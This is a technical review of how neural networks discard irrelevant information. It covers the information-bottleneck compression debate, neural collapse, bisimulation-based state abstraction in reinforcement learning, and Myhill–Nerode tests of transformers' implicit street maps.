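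Saxe and colleagues traced the difference to the shape of the activation function, using a model with a single hidden unit. A simpler version has four equally likely inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, and multiplies each by a weight w that grows during training. Tanh outputs are divided into 30 bins between −1 and 1. Rectified outputs are divided into 100 bins between zero and the largest activation reached in training, as they were by Saxe and colleagues.

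| Weight w | Tanh activations | Bits after binning | Rectified activations | Bits after binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ±0.01, ±0.03 | 1 | 0, 0, 0.01, 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.5 | ±0.46, ±0.91 | 2 | 0, 0, 0.5, 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | ±0.9999, ±1.0000 | 1 | 0, 0, 5, 15 | 1.5 |

The binned information in the tanh unit rises and then falls, because a large weight pushes the activations into the bins at the two ends. The fall looks like compression, but the tanh unit gives every input a different activation, so it discards nothing and its exact information is 2 bits throughout. The rectified unit does merge −3 with −1, yet its binned information never falls.

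The exact mutual information would not have helped either. If the input is continuous and the network has no randomness, I(X;T) is normally infinite, because the activations are real numbers with infinitely many digits. This is true even of rectification, which merges all the negative inputs but keeps every digit of the positive ones. If there are finitely many inputs, a tanh network almost always gives each one different activations, just as Nikolaou and colleagues proved for language models. The exact value in the 2017 experiment was therefore 12 bits in every layer, including the layer with three units, and training could not change it.

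To get an informative measure of how much information a layer holds, researchers have to assume bins or noise that are not part of the network. For example, multiplying all the weights into a linear layer by ten and dividing all the weights out of it by ten would not change the function the network computes. But with fixed bins, the layer would appear to hold a different amount of information.

A response on OpenReview, quoted in *Information Bottleneck* (2021), stated that Saxe and colleagues "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". Estimation does matter. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes that binning is harder when activations have no upper limit, and reports compression with estimators that adapt to the activations. But better estimation can't settle the dispute, because the answer depends on the assumed noise. Saxe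 and colleagues also studied linear networks, whose units just add up their weighted inputs. They could calculate the information in these networks exactly for a given level of noise, and they still saw no compression.

### Whether compression explains generalisation

Saxe and colleagues found that networks could generalise well or poorly whether or not they compressed. The tanh network compressed and generalised well. When they trained it on 30% of the data, it still compressed but overfitted, which means it did better on its training examples than on new ones. The rectified network generalised well without compressing. The linear networks never compressed, and some generalised well while others overfitted badly.

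To test whether randomness in training causes the compression, Saxe and colleagues removed it by training the tanh network on all the examples at every step. The network compressed just as much. They also found a flaw in the argument that wandering weights cause compression. That argument is about how the weights vary between training runs, whereas I(X;T) measures how much information a layer with one particular set of weights carries about its input.

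One of their experiments does support the idea that networks discard irrelevant details. They gave a linear network 100 inputs, of which 30 affected the correct answer and 70 were noise. The hidden layer's information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while its information about the 30 relevant ones increased and the total did not fall. The drop in irrelevant information happened during fitting, not in a later phase. Measuring only the total can therefore miss the loss that matters for abstraction. To detect it, an experimenter has to specify which distinctions are irrelevant and measure the information about them separately.

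### Noise inside the network

If the noise is part of the network, mutual information is finite and depends on the weights. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, added a small random number to the output of every hidden unit during training and use. A network trained to recognise handwritten digits made about 50 errors without noise and 51 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1.

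One of their examples is a single tanh unit that has to separate the input 3 from the inputs −3, −1 and 1. The weight starts at zero, so all four inputs produce the same activation and the unit carries no information about them. As the weight grows, the activations move apart and the information rises, to at most 2 bits. Then the activations for the three inputs that share a label converge at the flat end of the curve, where the noise makes them impossible to tell apart. The information drops with each merger, towards about 0.8 bits, the entropy of a three-to-one split.

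In a noisy version of the 2017 network, information about the input also fell when activations for inputs with the same label gathered into tight clusters. Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that the earlier experiments had been measuring this clustering too. Activations occupy fewer bins as they cluster, so the binned quantity tracks clustering even in a network that loses no information.

The results of Goldfeld and colleagues correct Saxe and colleagues on one point. Activation functions with flat ends are a common cause of clustering but not the only one, since Goldfeld and colleagues also found compression in a linear version of the network and in a small network with leaky rectification. But they agree with Saxe and colleagues that compression may not be what makes networks generalise. When they constrained the weights to prevent tight clusters, compression disappeared and test accuracy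 rose from 97% to 98%. In the unconstrained network, error on test data was rising late in training while two layers were still compressing.

In an ordinary network for handwritten digits, clustering showed up in the distances between images but not in their binned activations. Even with two bins per unit, nearly all of about 10,000 images had a unique combination of bins, because a layer of 128 units has 2¹²⁸ possible combinations. But after a single pass through the training data, images of the same digit were clearly closer together in the last two layers than images of different digits.

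### Networks that discard nothing before the last step

Clustering brings inputs closer together without making them identical, and some networks cannot merge two inputs even if training would favour it. *i-RevNet* (2018) describes a design of this kind. It splits the activations into two halves, a and b, and computes

a′ = a + F(b), b′ = b

where F can be any function, including one that merges inputs. The next block can change the other half. To run a block backwards, one calculates F(b′) and subtracts it from a′. For example, if F squares its input, then a = 5 and b = 3 become 14 and 3, and subtracting 3² from 14 gives 5 again. Squaring would merge 3 with −3, but b passes through unchanged, so the block as a whole keeps them apart. *Invertible Residual Networks* (2018) notes that this way of splitting gives exact formulas in both directions.

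A classifier made of invertible blocks can keep all the information in an image until the last step and still classify well. The invertible network that Jacobsen and colleagues used to construct images with identical scores classified about as well as standard networks.

A network can generalise without losing information layer by layer, as invertible networks do. It can rearrange the information until the last step is easy, which Buckner calls unfolding. Some neuroscientists even call a representation abstract when it keeps every variable. But invertible networks don't settle what ordinary networks do, since ordinary networks can merge inputs before the last step.

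### Neural collapse

The strongest evidence that ordinary classifiers drop distinctions within a category comes from their last layer before the output. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training networks that already classified every training example correctly. They found that the layer's activations for examples of the same category kept moving towards their average until the differences between them were negligible, which they call neural collapse. A thousand different training photographs of cats then produce almost the same list of numbers.

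In the odd-even example, a collapsed layer would have one cluster for even numbers and one for odd numbers. This would be close to the coarsest sufficient partition for the training labels. Measuring collapse, unlike measuring the compression phase, does not depend on a choice of bins, because one can compare the spread within each category directly with the distances between categories.

*Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) cites recent work proving that wide networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, exhibit neural collapse. It also cites a proof that collapse is globally optimal in deep residual networks and transformers with this kind of penalty, though training does not always reach an optimum.

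Papyan and colleagues suggested that collapse improves generalisation, but they defined it on the training examples. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that collapse does not hold on test images for an 18-layer residual network trained on small photographs in ten categories. Collapse on test images could not have been complete, because a network that mapped every new photograph of a cat to the average for cats would never mistake a cat for anything else, and real networks do make mistakes. Collapse on the training examples therefore shows that a network has nearly stopped distinguishing between the cats it was trained on, but not that it has learned which features of a new photograph are irrelevant.

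Complete collapse would also make a network's last layer less reusable. If a network were trained to label every breed "dog", its last-layer activations would be the same for a poodle and a greyhound, so nobody could use them to tell breeds apart.

### Dimensionality across layers

Researchers can also look for lost distinctions by counting the dimensions the activations occupy. A layer with 1,000 units represents each image as a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, but the points may lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a position on that surface.

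One can estimate it from the distances between neighbouring points. If the points are spread evenly over a small region of d dimensions, the probability that a point's second-nearest neighbour is more than r times as far away as its nearest one is

r^(−d)

For r = 2, this probability is 1/2 on a line, 1/4 on a flat sheet and about 1/1,000 in ten dimensions. Noise in the data can make the estimate too high, so *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2022) introduces a version that also uses more distant neighbours.

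Doimo used these estimates to map where images gather in each layer of a 152-layer residual network trained to classify photographs. The early layers removed groupings that were useless for classification, and by layer 34 all the images formed one broad cloud. Layer 97 had two peaks in density, one for animals and one for objects. The final categories appeared only around layer 140. Most of the sorting therefore happened in a few layers near the output. In a vision transformer, the peaks formed more gradually and were already present halfway through the network.

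What a network is trained to do also matters. Image GPT learns to generate images without category labels. Its representations were most closely related to categories in the middle layers, where an image's nearest neighbours tended to belong to the same category and the intrinsic dimension was lowest. Generating an image requires detail at the output that a classifier can discard, so there is no reason to expect the last layer of a generative network to be the most abstract.

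The number of units in a network is a poor guide to how much information it discards. Doimo found that the units in the last hidden layer of very wide classifiers split into groups that carried the same information, apart from independent noise. This happened only when the network made no errors on its training data and was trained with regularisation, which discourages overly complex solutions.

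A low intrinsic dimension doesn't prove that a layer has merged distinct points. If a layer squeezes a thick slab of points into a thin enough one, an estimate based on neighbours will give the dimension of a flat sheet, even though no two points have become identical. Like the binned estimate of information, it depends on the scale of measurement.

### Language models

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, looked for the two phases in OLMo2, a family of language models whose developers published copies from different stages of training. They ran 10,000 samples of web text through each copy and sorted the activations into soft bins. To do this, they scale each list of activations to length one, compare its direction with a set of random directions, and assign it partly to each, with larger shares for closer ones. Because only direction counts, multiplying all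 the activations by ten does not change these shares.

In the simplest version of the measurement, X is the current token and Y is the next one. In the model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), the activations first gained information about the next token. Then, as the model's predictions began improving more slowly, the activations lost information about the current token and kept most of their information about the next. The 32-billion-parameter model also went through both phases. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase but did not compress in the second, and slowly moved away from the ideal trade-off.

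These results show the two-phase pattern again, this time in much larger networks, but the old problem of interpretation remains. If, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved, a model's final representation is different for every prompt, it always determines the current token exactly, so the exact information about that token in the final layer can't fall. The experiment must have measured a fall in how clearly different tokens separate by direction, which again reflects clustering.

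Conklin and colleagues call a model optimally compressed when I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z) is close to 1, where Z is the representation. In the odd-even example, this ratio is 1/3 for the copy, 1/2 for the four classes and 1 for the odd-even grouping. But it would also be 1 for a representation that kept only a tenth of a bit about the input, if all of that information was about the answer. A model with a high ratio therefore keeps little irrelevant information, but it may also have lost relevant information. When Conklin and colleagues counted several tokens of context together, information about both the input and the output fell late in training. They suggest that both fell because the text before and after a given point is so similar in kind that a model can hardly compress one without the other.

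Language models also retain much information that they do not need to predict the next token. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that training does not guarantee an ideal bottleneck, and cites work that found rich information even in late layers. This is partly because residual connections carry earlier information forward unless a later block cancels it.

Compression was correlated with performance. Across 47 models from six families, Conklin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between the ratio and the average score on six benchmarks. Information about the next token alone had almost no correlation with the scores (0.08). This comparison can't show that compression causes better performance, since the models differed in their data and training methods. The ratio did not predict how well models followed instructions.

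The average score correlated more strongly, at 0.76, with how much information the activations contained about whether people had preferred a given response to an alternative. In two families of models, later training to follow instructions could increase this information while hardly changing how much the model retained about its input tokens. Conklin and colleagues suggest that most of the compression happens during the initial training on text, and that later training mainly changes which information is kept.

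## States that a reinforcement learning agent can merge

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A classifier or a language model gives one answer at a time, so a distinction matters if it affects that answer. An agent controlling a robot makes a series of choices, and a detail that makes no difference to its next move may matter ten moves later. Researchers have proposed several definitions of which situations an agent can treat as the same, and have trained neural networks to follow one of them.

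### Markov decision processes

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent is in a state s and chooses an action a. It receives a numerical reward R(s, a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). As in a Markov chain, these probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached s.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward. Q^π(s, a) is the expected total if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows policy π, and Q*(s, a) is the same quantity for the best possible policy. Many tasks discount later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is two steps away counts as 0.81.

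The following example has two actions, L and R, and no discounting.

| State | Action L | Action R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pays 1, ends | pays 0, ends |
| 2 | pays 1, ends | pays 0, ends |
| 3 | pays 0, leads to state 6 | pays 0, ends |
| 4 | pays 1, ends | pays 0.5, ends |
| 5 | pays 2, ends | pays 0, ends |
| 6 | pays 0, ends | pays 1, ends |

### Five criteria for merging

The strictest criterion, bisimulation, merges two states s and t only if every action a has the same immediate reward in both and the same probability of leading to each class G of merged states:

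R(s, a) = R(t, a) and P(G | s, a) = P(G | t, a)

This is the condition for merging states of a Markov chain, with rewards added and the test repeated for each action. The definition refers to the classes it is meant to produce, but for a finite MDP one can find them by repeated splitting. The procedure first groups states that have the same rewards, then splits any group whose members have different chances of reaching the other groups, and repeats this until nothing splits. In the example, state 3 starts in the same group as the end state because neither gives an immediate reward. They separate in the next round because L leads from state 3 to state 6.

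Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, arranged bisimulation and four looser criteria in a hierarchy. Applied to the example, they give these classes:

| What merged states must share | Classes |
|---|---|
| rewards and transitions (bisimulation) | {1, 2}, {3}, {4}, {5}, {6} |
| the value of each action under every policy | {1, 2}, {3}, {4}, {5}, {6} |
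| the value of each action under the best policy | {1, 2, 3}, {4}, {5}, {6} |
| the best action and its value | {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5}, {6} |
| the best action | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, {6} |

The first two criteria agree here because a bad policy could choose L in state 6, and then L would be worth 0 in state 3 but 1 in state 1. If either action in state 6 gave a reward of 1, the second criterion would merge state 3 with states 1 and 2, but bisimulation would still keep state 3 separate because its reward comes a step later. The third criterion depends only on the best policy, so L is worth 1 in all three states. Discounting would separate state 3 again, since a delayed reward would be worth less.

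*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, describes what each criterion guarantees for planning, which means calculating the best policy from a known MDP. With any of the first four criteria, the best policy for the merged MDP is also best for the original. The fourth gives the smallest merged MDP with this guarantee.

The fifth criterion can fail even though all merged states have the same best action. Suppose a start state offers two routes. L gives a reward of 0.5 and leads to state 1, for a total of 1.5, while R gives no immediate reward and leads to state 5, for a total of 2. If a planner merges states 1 and 5 but keeps the start state separate, both routes lead to the same class. L then seems better because of the extra 0.5, so the planner chooses the worse route.

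An agent that doesn't know the MDP has to learn from experience. In Q-learning, it keeps an estimate for each action in each class and moves that estimate towards the reward just received plus the best estimate for the class just reached. Under the first three criteria, the estimates converge and the resulting policy is optimal. Under the fourth, they may never converge. In the class {1, 2, 3, 4}, for example, R yields 0.5 in state 4 and 0 in the others, so its estimate depends on which states the agent has been visiting. The estimates do converge if the agent's way of choosing actions stays fixed. Either way, L ends up with the higher estimate, and choosing the action with the highest estimate is optimal. Under the fifth criterion, Q-learning can settle on the wrong policy, as the planner did. Methods that try out whole policies and compare their results may still work, because choosing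 L throughout the merged class is the best choice there.

Walsh and colleagues illustrate the differences with a small grid world in which a state consists of a horizontal position, a vertical position, a colour and a counter. The horizontal position alone determines the best action, but an agent that plans with only this information gets a suboptimal policy. The two positions together also determine the best action's value, and an agent that plans with both gets an optimal policy. The colour is needed only to determine the values of the other actions, because the penalty for changing the colour depends on the current one. The counter is irrelevant under all three criteria.

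Whether a detail is irrelevant therefore depends on how the agent will use the merged states. Predicting when rewards arrive requires separating state 3 from state 1. Evaluating alternatives to the best action requires separating state 4. An agent that only has to act in the listed states, and never has to choose which of them to reach, can even ignore the difference between states 1 and 5.

The looser criteria are harder to apply, since finding which states share an optimal value normally requires solving the task first. Walsh and colleagues propose solving a sample of related tasks and reusing the grouping in new ones. Bisimulation requires only the rewards and transitions, but it preserves values only for policies that treat merged states alike. Suppose one state leads to state 1 and another leads to state 2, with no reward on the way. These two starting states are bisimilar, yet a policy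 that chooses L in state 1 and R in state 2 earns 1 from the first and 0 from the second. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar case to correct the 2006 hierarchy, in which bisimulation preserves the value of every policy.

### Distances between states

Two camera images of a road are almost never exactly equivalent, so exact criteria would merge hardly anything. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) argues for this reason that states should be merged when they are only approximately alike. But a tolerance alone does not sort states into classes, because two states can each be within tolerance of a third but not of each other. A bisimulation metric avoids this problem by measuring the distance between each pair of states instead of deciding whether they are equivalent.

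Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces*, extend distances that they had defined for finite MDPs in 2004. In one common form, the distance is

d(s, t) = max over a of [(1 − c) |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + c W(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a))]

where c is between 0 and 1 and sets how much the future counts. W is the Wasserstein or "earth mover's" distance, which is the least total effort needed to turn one distribution of next states into the other, if moving probability from one state to another costs their distance d. If each action has only one possible next state, W is simply the distance between the two next states. States are at distance zero exactly when they are bisimilar.

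With c = 0.5, the example gives these distances from state 1:

| Other state | Distance from state 1 | Where the difference lies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | nowhere |
| 4 | 0.25 | the reward for R |
| 5 | 0.5 | the reward for L |
| 3 | 0.75 | the reward for L and the state it leads to |

State 3 is the furthest away, although without discounting its actions have the same optimal values as those of state 1. The metric is a graded version of bisimulation, so it measures differences in what an agent would have to predict. It also limits differences in value. If c is at least as large as the discount factor, the optimal values of two states differ by at most d(s, t)/(1 − c). Nearby states must therefore have similar values, but distant states can also have similar values. The bound requires c to be below 1, so it does not apply to tasks without discounting. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted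 Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) is about the theory for those tasks.

### Deep Bisimulation for Control

Calculating the bisimulation distance between every pair of images is impossible, and so is checking every action if the actions are continuous, like the forces on a robot's joints. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) introduced Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), which approximates these distances with a neural network. The network is an encoder that turns each image into a list of numbers z, and it is trained to make the distance between two lists match the bisimulation distance between the two situations.

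The agent stores what it saw, what it did, the reward and what it saw next. Training then draws pairs of stored steps, i and j, and adjusts the encoder to reduce

(‖z_i − z_j‖₁ − |r_i − r_j| − γ W₂(P̂(z_i, a_i), P̂(z_j, a_j)))²

Here ‖z_i − z_j‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of the two lists, r_i and r_j are the rewards, and P̂ is a second network that predicts the next representation as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. W₂ is a version of the earth mover's distance that has a simple formula for such distributions. Training alternates between the encoder, the predictor and the policy.

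Suppose two images show a walking robot in the same pose in front of different videos. If the agent takes the same action in both, the reward and the robot's next pose will be the same. As the predictor learns this, the target distance shrinks towards zero and the encoder learns to ignore the video. An encoder trained to reconstruct the image would have to keep the video, since it fills most of the pixels.

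The method uses the actions the agent took, whereas the exact metric uses the action that separates the two states most. The method also calculates its target from its own representations, so errors in the encoder can affect what it learns next.

Zhang and colleagues also show that merging all states within a distance ε of each other changes the optimal values by at most 2ε/((1 − γ)(1 − c)). This bound can be loose. If γ and c are both 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the bound is 2, while the highest possible total for rewards between 0 and 1 is 10.

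The researchers tested DBC on nine tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, in which an agent moves simulated bodies and sees only images. With plain backgrounds, a method that learns to reconstruct images generally did best. When they put moving circles behind the body, DBC's performance held steady while the other methods' declined, and with natural videos DBC did substantially better than the others. An agent trained with the circles also coped with videos it had never seen.

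In a driving simulator, the agent had to drive as far as possible along a highway without hitting any of 20 other vehicles, using five cameras on the roof. Zhang and colleagues compared DBC with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that learns directly from the images, and with DeepMDP, which trains its encoder to predict rewards and the representation of the next state. The table gives averages over 100 episodes.

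| Measure | SAC | DeepMDP | DBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful episodes | 12% | 17% | 24% |
| Distance in metres | 123 | 107 | 179 |
| Crash intensity | 4,604 | 1,958 | 2,673 |

DBC drove the furthest, but DeepMDP had milder crashes. The learning curves compare only three training runs per method, and a success rate of 24% is low for driving.

The encoder drops whatever does not affect the reward, so it can merge states that must be distinguished when the reward changes. Zhang and colleagues trained an encoder on walking and reused it for standing and running, which depend on much the same features of the body. They expect the same encoder to fail when the task is picking up objects, because representing objects does not help an agent that is rewarded only for walking.

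### Later evaluations

Luo and colleagues tested five methods that learn behavioural distances, including DBC, against SAC and DeepMDP. They used 20 tasks in which the agent receives measurements such as joint angles, and 14 in which it sees images. Varying the distractions gave 370 combinations, and DBC did worst overall.

The next table shows scores out of 1,000, each averaged over five training runs, on two of the tasks that Zhang and colleagues featured. In one, a simulated finger spins an object, and in the other, a two-legged figure walks. "DBC-normed" is a later version of DBC that limits how large the representations can get.

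| Method | Finger, plain | Finger, grey video | Walker, plain | Walker, grey video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 918 | 977 | 786 | 650 |
| DeepMDP | 974 | 983 | 956 | 869 |
| DBC | 838 | 0 | 659 | 147 |
| DBC-normed | 914 | 975 | 942 | 885 |

Earlier work usually tested agents with grey video backgrounds, but across the 14 tasks these were not much harder than plain backgrounds for SAC and DeepMDP. A good score on them is therefore weak evidence that learning distances helped. DBC's failures also don't show that the idea of bisimulation is wrong, since a mostly technical change made the method work on both of these tasks.

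To measure directly whether an encoder ignores distractions, Luo and colleagues compared two averages. P is the distance between representations of the same situation with different distractions, and N is the distance between representations of two randomly chosen observations. The denoising factor is

(N − P) / (N + P)

The score is 1 if the encoder ignores the distractions, and 0 if changing only the distraction moves the representation as far as picking another observation does. For example, P = 1 and N = 4 give 0.6. An encoder can score 1 and still lose information that the agent needs. If it recorded only a robot's height, P would be zero and N would not. The score therefore detects when an encoder keeps distinctions it should have dropped, but not when it drops ones it should have kept, so one also has to look at rewards.

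SimSR, another of the distance-learning methods, had the best rewards and denoising factors on most tasks with measurements. Luo and colleagues traced much of its success to two features other than its distance learning. SimSR trains its encoder to predict its own next representation, as DeepMDP does, and rescales every representation to a standard length. When they added a similar rescaling to DeepMDP, its score on a hard finger-turning task rose from 168 to 926, compared with 885 for SimSR. On a four-legged running task, it rose from 381 to 891, compared with 847 for SimSR.

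Luo and colleagues then trained a separate encoder only to match behavioural distances, while a SAC agent collected the data. This encoder learned to ignore some of the noise, but less than an encoder trained only to predict its own next representation. Training an encoder on both objectives generally gave no improvement over prediction alone. RAP was the best method on most image tasks, but Luo and colleagues note that one setting in its published code almost switches off the part that learns behavioural distances, so its results don't show that learning them helps.

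These results also have a theoretical explanation. The exact bisimulation metric always gives distance zero to two observations that differ only in an irrelevant background, but the practical methods measure distance under the agent's current policy, which may respond to the background. Suppose two actions are equally good in the long run, but one gives its reward immediately and the other gives it later. An optimal policy could choose the first action when one video plays in the background and the second when another does. The immediate rewards would then differ, so the policy-based metric would separate two situations that the agent could safely merge.

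These experiments covered simulated bodies and based every method on SAC, so the results may differ for other kinds of tasks. They suggest that predicting the next representation finds irrelevant details better than training on explicit distances does. Researchers have still continued to develop the distances. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) applies them to exploration, and *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) tests a new method on harder visual distractions, robot manipulation and a simulated swimmer with 100 links.

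### Rewards that the agent rarely sees

If an agent in a maze gets a reward only at the exit, every reward it stores before finding the exit is zero. The encoder can then reduce its training error to zero by mapping the whole maze to a single point, because the rewards and the predicted next representations are equal for all states, which makes the target distance between any two states zero. A policy that receives the same representation everywhere can't learn to turn left at one junction and right at another, which makes the exit even harder to find.

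Finding the exit once may not be enough to undo this. If one stored step in 1,000 has a reward, only about 0.2% of randomly drawn pairs include it. In the other pairs, only a difference between the predicted next states can keep two states apart, so information about the exit has to spread backwards through the maze one step at a time. It also weakens with each step, so with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 500 steps away adds less than 0.01 to the distance between a state that leads to it and one that does not.

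Measuring distance under the current policy can miss rewards even when they are only one action away. If the earlier example had a seventh state that paid 1 for L and 5 for R, that state would be at distance zero from state 1 while the agent always chose L. If the encoder merged the two, the agent could no longer learn to choose R in one and L in the other. The exact metric would keep them apart because it covers every action, including those the agent never tries.

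Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, studied this problem of rewards that are mostly zero or nearly constant. Besides limiting the size of representations, they gave the agent additional rewards of its own and trained the encoder to help predict which action led from one observation to the next. This prediction task forces the encoder to keep details that the agent can control, whether or not they have brought a reward yet. Luo and colleagues left out both the additional rewards and the prediction task to isolate the effect of learning distances, so their results for DBC-normed do not show how well these additions work.

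Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance*, group states by what the agent can control, without using rewards, so an agent can learn the grouping before it has found any reward. But this grouping may merge states that differ in something important that the agent can't influence. A car's steering and brakes work the same way at a red light as at a green one, so this criterion alone doesn't train the encoder to distinguish the two.

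## Taxi routes that a sequence model should treat as the same place

Unlike a reinforcement learning agent, which usually receives a description of its current state, a model that predicts sequences receives only a history, such as the moves of a game so far or the turns of a taxi ride. Many histories lead to the same situation. In a grid of two-way streets, a taxi that drives north and then east reaches the same corner as one that drives east and then north. The same streets lead on from that corner, so the difference between the two routes is irrelevant to which turns are possible from then on.

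### The Myhill–Nerode relation

Computer scientists have had an exact definition of when two histories count as the same since the 1950s. Let L be a set of valid strings, for example all the legal sequences of moves in a game. Two strings s and t are equivalent when, for every string x,

sx is in L if and only if tx is in L

where sx means s followed by x, and x may be empty. In other words, every continuation is valid after both histories or after neither.

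Suppose L contains the strings of zeros and ones with an even number of ones. The strings 1011 and 01 are equivalent because both have an odd number of ones, so appending a string x makes both valid if x has an odd number of ones and neither valid otherwise. The strings 1 and 11 are not equivalent, because 11 is already valid and 1 is not. All strings therefore fall into two classes, odd and even. Someone who reads a string from left to right only has to remember the current class and switch it at every 1, and can forget the length of the string and where the ones were.

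John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved that a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time, can recognise L if and only if the number of classes is finite. The smallest such automaton has one state for each class. For instance, no finite automaton can check whether brackets match, because each number of open brackets requires a different continuation and therefore its own class.

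The definition covers continuations of any length, which matters even in simple cases. For example, suppose a counter starts at the left end of a row of five squares and can move left (L), move right (R) or stay. A history is valid if the counter never leaves the row.

| Current square | Legal next moves | Is LL legal? | Is RR legal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay, R | no | yes |
| 2 | L, stay, R | no | yes |
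| 3 | L, stay, R | yes | yes |
| 4 | L, stay, R | yes | no |
| 5 | L, stay | yes | no |

Grouping histories by their legal next moves would merge squares 2, 3 and 4, because all three allow the same moves. Comparing which sequences of two moves are legal separates all five squares. Bisimulation applies a similar test to the states of a decision process, but it compares rewards and transition probabilities instead of legal moves.

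Before transformers became common, researchers used this relation to study recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a list of numbers at each step. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) applied Dana Angluin's L* algorithm to these networks. The algorithm builds an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question. The first is whether a particular string is valid, which the researchers answered by having the network classify it. The algorithm treats two histories as the same state until it finds a continuation that is valid after one but not the other. Once it has a complete automaton, the second question is whether that automaton is correct, and a counterexample makes the algorithm split a state. Weiss and colleagues answered this question by comparing the automaton with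 a simplified, finite version of the network's states.

### Learning Manhattan from directions

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the Myhill–Nerode relation to test whether transformers had learned a street map. They took the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave the origin, the destination and a list of compass directions, such as north or south-east. The transformers learned to predict the next direction without being given the map.

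Each model was trained on one of three sets of routes: shortest paths (2.9 million routes), shortest paths on maps with randomly altered street lengths (31 million), or random walks (91 million). The models did well by ordinary standards. Given new pairs of origin and destination, they produced valid routes 96 to 99% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path model were the shortest possible.

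The usual test of such a model is whether its most probable next token is legal. Vafa and colleagues show that a model can do well on this test without any information about the state of the game it is playing. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, all seven are open on more than 99% of boards, so a model that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 almost always suggests a legal move.

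They therefore tested longer continuations. A state in the taxi task consists of the current intersection and the destination, since the route has to end in the right place. The compression test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two routes to the same state. The model "allows" a continuation if it gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. The distinction test takes routes to two different states and finds the shortest continuations that separate them, meaning those that are legal after the first route but not after the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model also allows only after the first route. Precision is calculated from the shortest continuations that the model allows only after the first route, and is the share of them that really do separate the two states.

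| Training routes | Next turn legal | Intersection decoded from activations | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered street lengths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model separated different states almost perfectly but failed to merge half of the pairs of routes that led to the same state. It scored 100% on compression when Vafa and colleagues looked only one turn ahead, so its failures appeared only in longer continuations.

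These failures are errors because the same continuations are legal after both routes, so if the model's answers differ, at least one is wrong. They are also compatible with the 99% in the decoding column. A linear decoder can recover the intersection from the activations even if two routes to it produce different activations, and that difference can still affect the output.

The compression test is very strict. The researchers sampled 30 continuations after one route and counted the pair as a failure if any turn in any of them had a probability below 1% after the other route. If each continuation has 50 turns, that makes 1,500 comparisons per pair. If the comparisons are independent, a disagreement on about one turn in 2,000 would be enough to fail about half of the pairs. Even a turn with a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other counts as a disagreement.

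The shortest-path model's low recall is also hard to interpret. Even a perfect predictor of shortest paths would give almost no probability to legal turns that lead away from the destination, so it would fail to "allow" many legal continuations. The random-walk model is a fairer test because its training routes included all kinds of legal turns.

### The reconstructed map and the detours

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each model's routes implied. They kept the real intersections and used real streets wherever possible. When a model's route made an illegal turn, they added a false street in that direction, choosing the street that made as much of the remaining route legal as possible. The resulting maps had streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed over other streets. For comparison, they took correct routes and relabelled turns at random so that errors were as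 common as in the random-walk model's routes. The map from these routes looked much more like Manhattan.

Another test replaced some of a model's turns with random legal turns that left the destination reachable. The table shows the percentage of trips that remained valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
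| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

A detour puts the shortest-path model on a route unlike any in its training data. A model that grouped routes by where they led would handle this, because the detour would only put it at another familiar intersection. The shortest-path model can therefore predict routes very well without grouping them this way.

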